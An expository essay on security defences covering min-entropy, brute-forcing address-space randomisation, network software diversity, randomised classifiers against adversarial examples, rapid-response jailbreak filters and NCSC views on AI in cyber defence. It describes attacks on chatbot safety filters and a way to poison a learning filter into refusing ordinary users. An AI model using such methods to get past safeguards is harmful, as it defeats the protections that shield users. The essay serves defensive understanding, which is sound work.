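Entropy can make a secret look much safer than it is, because it averages over all the possibilities, while an attacker can go straight to the likeliest. Suppose a device chooses a secret number. Half the time it picks 0, and otherwise it picks evenly from about a million other numbers (2²⁰). The entropy is 11 bits, the same as for a number drawn evenly from 2,048 possibilities. But an attacker who guesses 0 succeeds half the time against this device, and only one time in 2,048 against the even draw. Cryptographers often use min-entropy instead, which depends only on the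 probability p of the likeliest value:

H_min = −log₂ p.

For this device it is one bit. Passwords that people choose for themselves have the same weakness, since many people choose the same few.

Averages over attacks can mislead too. Ashby's formula weights each disturbance by how often it occurs. That makes sense for the weather, but attackers choose how often each attack occurs, and they use one more often when they find that it works. A defence that stopped 99% of last year's attacks may stop none of this year's if this year's are all copies of the 1% it missed.

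### Guessing a secret that keeps changing

Suppose a system has n equally likely secret configurations and an attacker can test one per guess. A single guess succeeds with probability 1/n, whether or not the system ever changes. If the secret stays fixed, the attacker can cross off each wrong guess. The right one is equally likely to be anywhere in the attacker's list, so the expected number of guesses is

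(1 + 2 + … + n)/n = (n + 1)/2.

If the system draws a new secret after every guess, the attacker gains nothing by crossing off failed guesses. Each guess succeeds with probability 1/n, so the attacker needs n guesses on average. Redrawing therefore multiplies the average number of guesses by 2n/(n + 1) compared with a fixed secret, which is always less than two. With 64 configurations, the average rises from 32.5 guesses to 64. The defender could do as well by keeping the secret fixed and choosing it from 128 configurations.

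Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004), in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, showed that this limit matters in practice. Address randomisation rearranges a program's memory at random each time the program starts. It is aimed at attackers who exploit a buffer overflow on a machine that does not run code they have put into memory themselves. These attackers have to use code that is already there, such as a library function for running commands, so they need its address.

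Shacham and colleagues attacked a protected version of 32-bit Linux that gave the library only 65,536 possible positions, or 16 bits of randomness. Older attacks also had to guess the position of another region of memory, which raised the total to at least 25 bits. Shacham and colleagues avoided the second guess by using an address that the program had left in a convenient place.

Researchers added a buffer overflow to the Apache web server, modelled on a real one, and used it to guess the address of a function that makes a program pause. A wrong guess crashed the process handling the connection, and Apache started another with the same layout. A right guess made the connection hang for 16 seconds. From that address they could work out where every other function in the same library was. In ten trials the attack took 216 seconds on average and at most 810.

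Because Apache kept its layout after each crash, the attack needed about 32,768 guesses on average. Restarting with a new layout each time would have raised the average to 65,536, which would take about seven minutes. Increasing the number of possible layouts helps far more. Shacham and colleagues expected 64-bit machines to have at least 40 bits available for randomisation, and guessing 40 bits at the speed of their attack would take more than a century on average.

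Some kinds of extra variety would not have helped. Shuffling the functions within the library when a program starts would create a huge number of layouts, but an attacker who needs only one function would still have to guess only one address.

Most servers and phones now have 64-bit processors, which makes blindly guessing an address much less practical, so attackers try to learn it instead. Chen, Cam and Xu (2021), in *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Dynamic Network Diversity*, cite attacks in which the attacker infers a program's layout from side effects of its behaviour, including its use of the cache, a processor's small, fast memory. Other attackers read the program's code while it is running and assemble an attack from what they find.

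Redrawing the layout can help by much more than a factor of two against attackers who exploit leaks. If a leak reveals the whole layout and the attacker needs ten seconds to use it, a layout that changes every second will have changed by then, while one that changes daily almost never will have. Shacham and colleagues had already noted that frequent redrawing limits the damage from a leak.

The limit of two holds only if a wrong guess reveals nothing except that it was wrong. If a four-digit lock clicks when a digit is right, a thief can solve one digit at a time and open it in an average of 22 tries. If the lock chose a new code after every try, the clicks would be useless and the average would rise to 10,000. The case Adams and colleagues made for constantly changing systems is therefore strong when attackers learn a lot from each look at a system, but weak when they only guess.

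### Changing on a schedule or after an alarm

Chen, Cam and Xu compared several ways of varying the software on a network. They simulated 6,325 computers, linked the way real users were on Twitter and on Friendfeed, a service that collected people's social media posts. Each computer ran an operating system and one or two other programs. Under monoculture, every computer ran the same version of each program. In the other cases, each program had ten interchangeable versions, each with its own flaw. The attacker began with ten compromised programs and had exploits for half the versions.

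With static diversity, the defender assigned versions only once. With scheduled change, the defender replaced half of the programs every five time steps with randomly chosen versions. With alert-driven change, the defender replaced the programs that a detector flagged. The detector missed 10% of compromised programs and wrongly flagged about 10% of uncompromised ones. A hybrid strategy combined scheduled and alert-driven change.

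Chen and colleagues measured how much longer the attacker took, compared with monoculture, to control more than a third of the computers. They chose a third because common methods for keeping a network running when some machines are compromised stop working beyond that point. The results are averages over 500 runs of 500 steps each. The last column comes from a separate experiment with 20 versions of each program.

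| Strategy | Extra steps the attacker needed | Extra exploits the attacker needed (share of all exploits) | Share of versions that could be flawed before the attacker passed one third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert-driven | 412 | 40% | 80% |
| Hybrid | 269 | 30% | 75% |
| Scheduled | 10 | 30% | 60% |
| Static | 10 | 20% | 55% |

Scheduled change slowed the attacker no more than leaving the network alone, because the defender replaced programs without regard to which ones the attacker could exploit. This sometimes replaced a compromised program with a clean one, but it also replaced programs the attacker couldn't exploit with ones the attacker could. To keep the attacker below a third of the computers, the defender had to change half of the programs every two steps or 90% of them every five. Some slower schedules, such as changing half of the programs every six steps or less often, let the attacker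 do more damage than static diversity did.

Scheduled change, rather than alert-driven change, kept the worst damage lowest when the attacker had more than 21 of the 30 exploits. So many programs were compromised by then that the detector's misses mattered, and a schedule eventually reaches programs that no alarm has flagged. With alert-driven change, the defender replaced anywhere from 0.7% to 59% of programs per step, depending on the detector's error rates and on how much damage was tolerable.

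Having more versions helped under every strategy, and it helped most when the defender made changes in response to alerts. Against an attacker with one exploit for each program, three versions were enough to keep the attacker to less than a third of the computers, even if the defender never changed anything.

These numbers come from a simulation with simple rules, and Chen and colleagues warn that they may not hold in other settings. The simulation assumed that the versions shared no flaws, and further experiments showed that this assumption made diversity look better than it is. The attacker also could not disable the detector. The simulation started after the break-in, so it didn't test whether a moving target confuses attackers who are still scouting.

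The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of variety. Replacing a flagged program removes the intruder as well as changing the version, and the simulated monoculture had no detector and no clean-up. A network that ran one version everywhere and reinstalled it after each alarm might have got part of the benefit, although the attacker could have reused the same exploit straight away. The alerts clearly do provide Ashby's order of play, because the defender sees something of the attack before responding.

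### Choosing a classifier at random

Some defences must act before any alarm. An image classifier, for example, must label each picture as it arrives, and attackers may have had a copy to practise on. Game theorists would suggest a mixed strategy, choosing among moves at random with fixed probabilities. A goalkeeper who always dives left concedes every penalty that goes to the right, but one who picks either side with equal probability dives the correct way half the time, even if the penalty taker knows how the goalkeeper decides.

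Pinot and colleagues applied this idea to adversarial examples in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020). They proved that the game between a classifier and its attacker has no pair of fixed choices where neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. Any classifier has a best attack, another classifier does better against that attack, and the new classifier has a best attack of its own. They conclude that no fixed classifier can withstand every attack.

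Their remedy is to take a classifier h₁, find the best attack on it, and build a second classifier h₂ that performs best against that attack. The system then chooses between the two at random. Because of how h₂ is built, efficient attacks on one classifier should fail on the other. Pinot and colleagues proved that such a mixture can do strictly better than any fixed classifier. Their result applies to attackers who are penalised for the changes they make, as *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) points out.

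They acknowledge that the system is now also open to attacks on h₂. Suppose an attacker can fool h₁ on 50 of 100 photographs. On 40 of those, no single alteration fools both classifiers, so choosing between them at random with equal odds halves the expected errors to 20. On the other ten, one alteration fools both, so all ten errors remain. Suppose h₂ can also be fooled on ten of the 50 photographs where h₁ was safe, which adds five expected errors. The total falls from 50 to 35. But if one alteration fools both classifiers on 40 of the first 50 photographs, and h₂ can be fooled on 40 of the rest, the total rises to 65, and the defender would do better with h₁ alone. As with a stack of filters, the gain depends on whether the two classifiers fail on different attacks.

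*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* proves that the duality gap is zero when the attacker can also randomise. This gap is the difference between the best average result the defender can guarantee by moving second and by moving first. A defender who randomises therefore loses essentially nothing by moving first and publishing the probabilities, provided that each individual draw stays secret. Even the best randomised defence may still fail on most images.

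*Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023) describes existing general methods for finding the best mixture as impractical or infeasible for this game. Some of them must store every strategy that either side has tried, which is too much for medium or large sets of images.

Simpler random defences have done badly against attackers who know about them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked defences that randomly resize, pad or crop an image before classifying it. Because an attacker can't predict the random choice, they averaged over many possible choices to find an alteration to the image that worked against most of them. The classifiers' accuracy fell to zero. Recent defences for language models have also often failed when tested with attacks designed around them.

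This is consistent with the theorem of Pinot and colleagues. Their two classifiers are meant to fail on different alterations. A classifier that is given a slightly different crop each time mostly keeps the same weaknesses, so one alteration worked against nearly all of the defence's many possible states.

### How fast defenders learn

If attackers will eventually find a way past any defence of this kind, it matters how long each discovery stays useful. Suppose attackers find a new way past a filter every ten days, and each works until the defender blocks it. A defender who takes five days to respond is exposed half the time, one who takes a day is exposed a tenth of the time, and one who takes ten days or more is always exposed, even if all three have the same set of responses. Speed is a kind of variety here, in Chin and colleagues' sense of temporal variety, because a response that arrives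 too late is not really available.

In *Rapid Response*, Peng and colleagues (2024) tested this approach against jailbreaks. When the defender sees a new jailbreak, a language model writes many variations on it, and the defender uses these to train a filter that screens the chatbot's inputs. Given one example of each of several jailbreaking strategies, their best method cut the success rate of similar attacks more than 240-fold and that of dissimilar variants more than 15-fold.

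In Ashby's terms, the defender uses one observed attack to build a response that covers many, including some that nobody has tried yet. This works only if the defender notices the first successful attack and that attack isn't catastrophic. It also helps less against an attacker who has a wholly new strategy or saves a good jailbreak for a single important use. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls for security systems that can learn continuously under pressure from attackers, but if a filter learns from what people send it, attackers could disguise harmless requests as attacks until it started refusing ordinary users.

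A chatbot is an easy case because one company controls the filter and can undo a bad update within minutes. Most organisations are slower. Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), discusses why in the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (September 2026). He starts from the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are always technical and defenders' problems are always political.

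*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports Chismon's argument that an attacker's software can detect whether an exploit worked, and that AI agents do well with such clear signals. Defenders often have no equivalent sign of success. They also act on live systems, where a bad patch can cut off remote access for the whole staff, so a person has to weigh each action and answer for it. Chismon adds that a company's board may see little difference between an attack and a botched defence, except that it can reprimand the defenders and not the attacker.

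*Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers* (Heaton, 2026) repeats some of the NCSC's examples of delay. Someone has to approve the budget for replacing an old server, find a time when systems can go down for patching, and agree to a firewall change when nobody is sure what it will break. These delays don't come from a shortage of possible responses, since a company may know exactly which patch it needs and still wait weeks to install it.

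Such delays are now riskier. According to NCSC guidance quoted by Assured (2025), the time between a flaw's disclosure and its first exploitation has shrunk to days. If attackers need five days to exploit a flaw and a company patches once a month, a typical flaw is open to attack for about ten days. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* reports that the agency also thinks AI can already cut reconnaissance and the search for flaws from weeks to minutes.

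Automatic responses are quick, but they can cause the harm an attacker wants. Shacham and colleagues considered a program that watches for the crashes their guessing attack causes. An administrator would probably need longer than 216 seconds to work out what was happening, so the program would have to respond without human help. If it shut the server down after one crash, anyone who could cause a crash could take the website offline. If it waited for ten crashes in a minute, an attacker could make nine guesses a minute and get in after about two and a half days on average. Blocking the sender's address wouldn't stop an attacker with a large network of hijacked computers, because each computer would need to connect only once.

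It is less clear that AI will favour attackers overall. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists 44 ways AI may affect cyber conflict and finds no single answer. In *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) points to work with the NCSC on how defenders can use AI to harden systems and detect threats. Martin reports that software makers issued patches at record rates in the months before September 2026, and that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. But patches protect only those who install them, and many intrusions are discovered late.

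Chismon doesn't think defenders should avoid AI. The NCSC advises them to start with low-risk jobs, such as summarising threat reports for human analysts, and to judge any automatic action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. By that test, a company might let software cut a single laptop off the network without approval, since a mistake would inconvenience one person and take a minute to undo. It would probably still want someone to approve shutting down the payment system. If managers settle such questions before an attack, they won't have to go through the slow, political part of the response during it.
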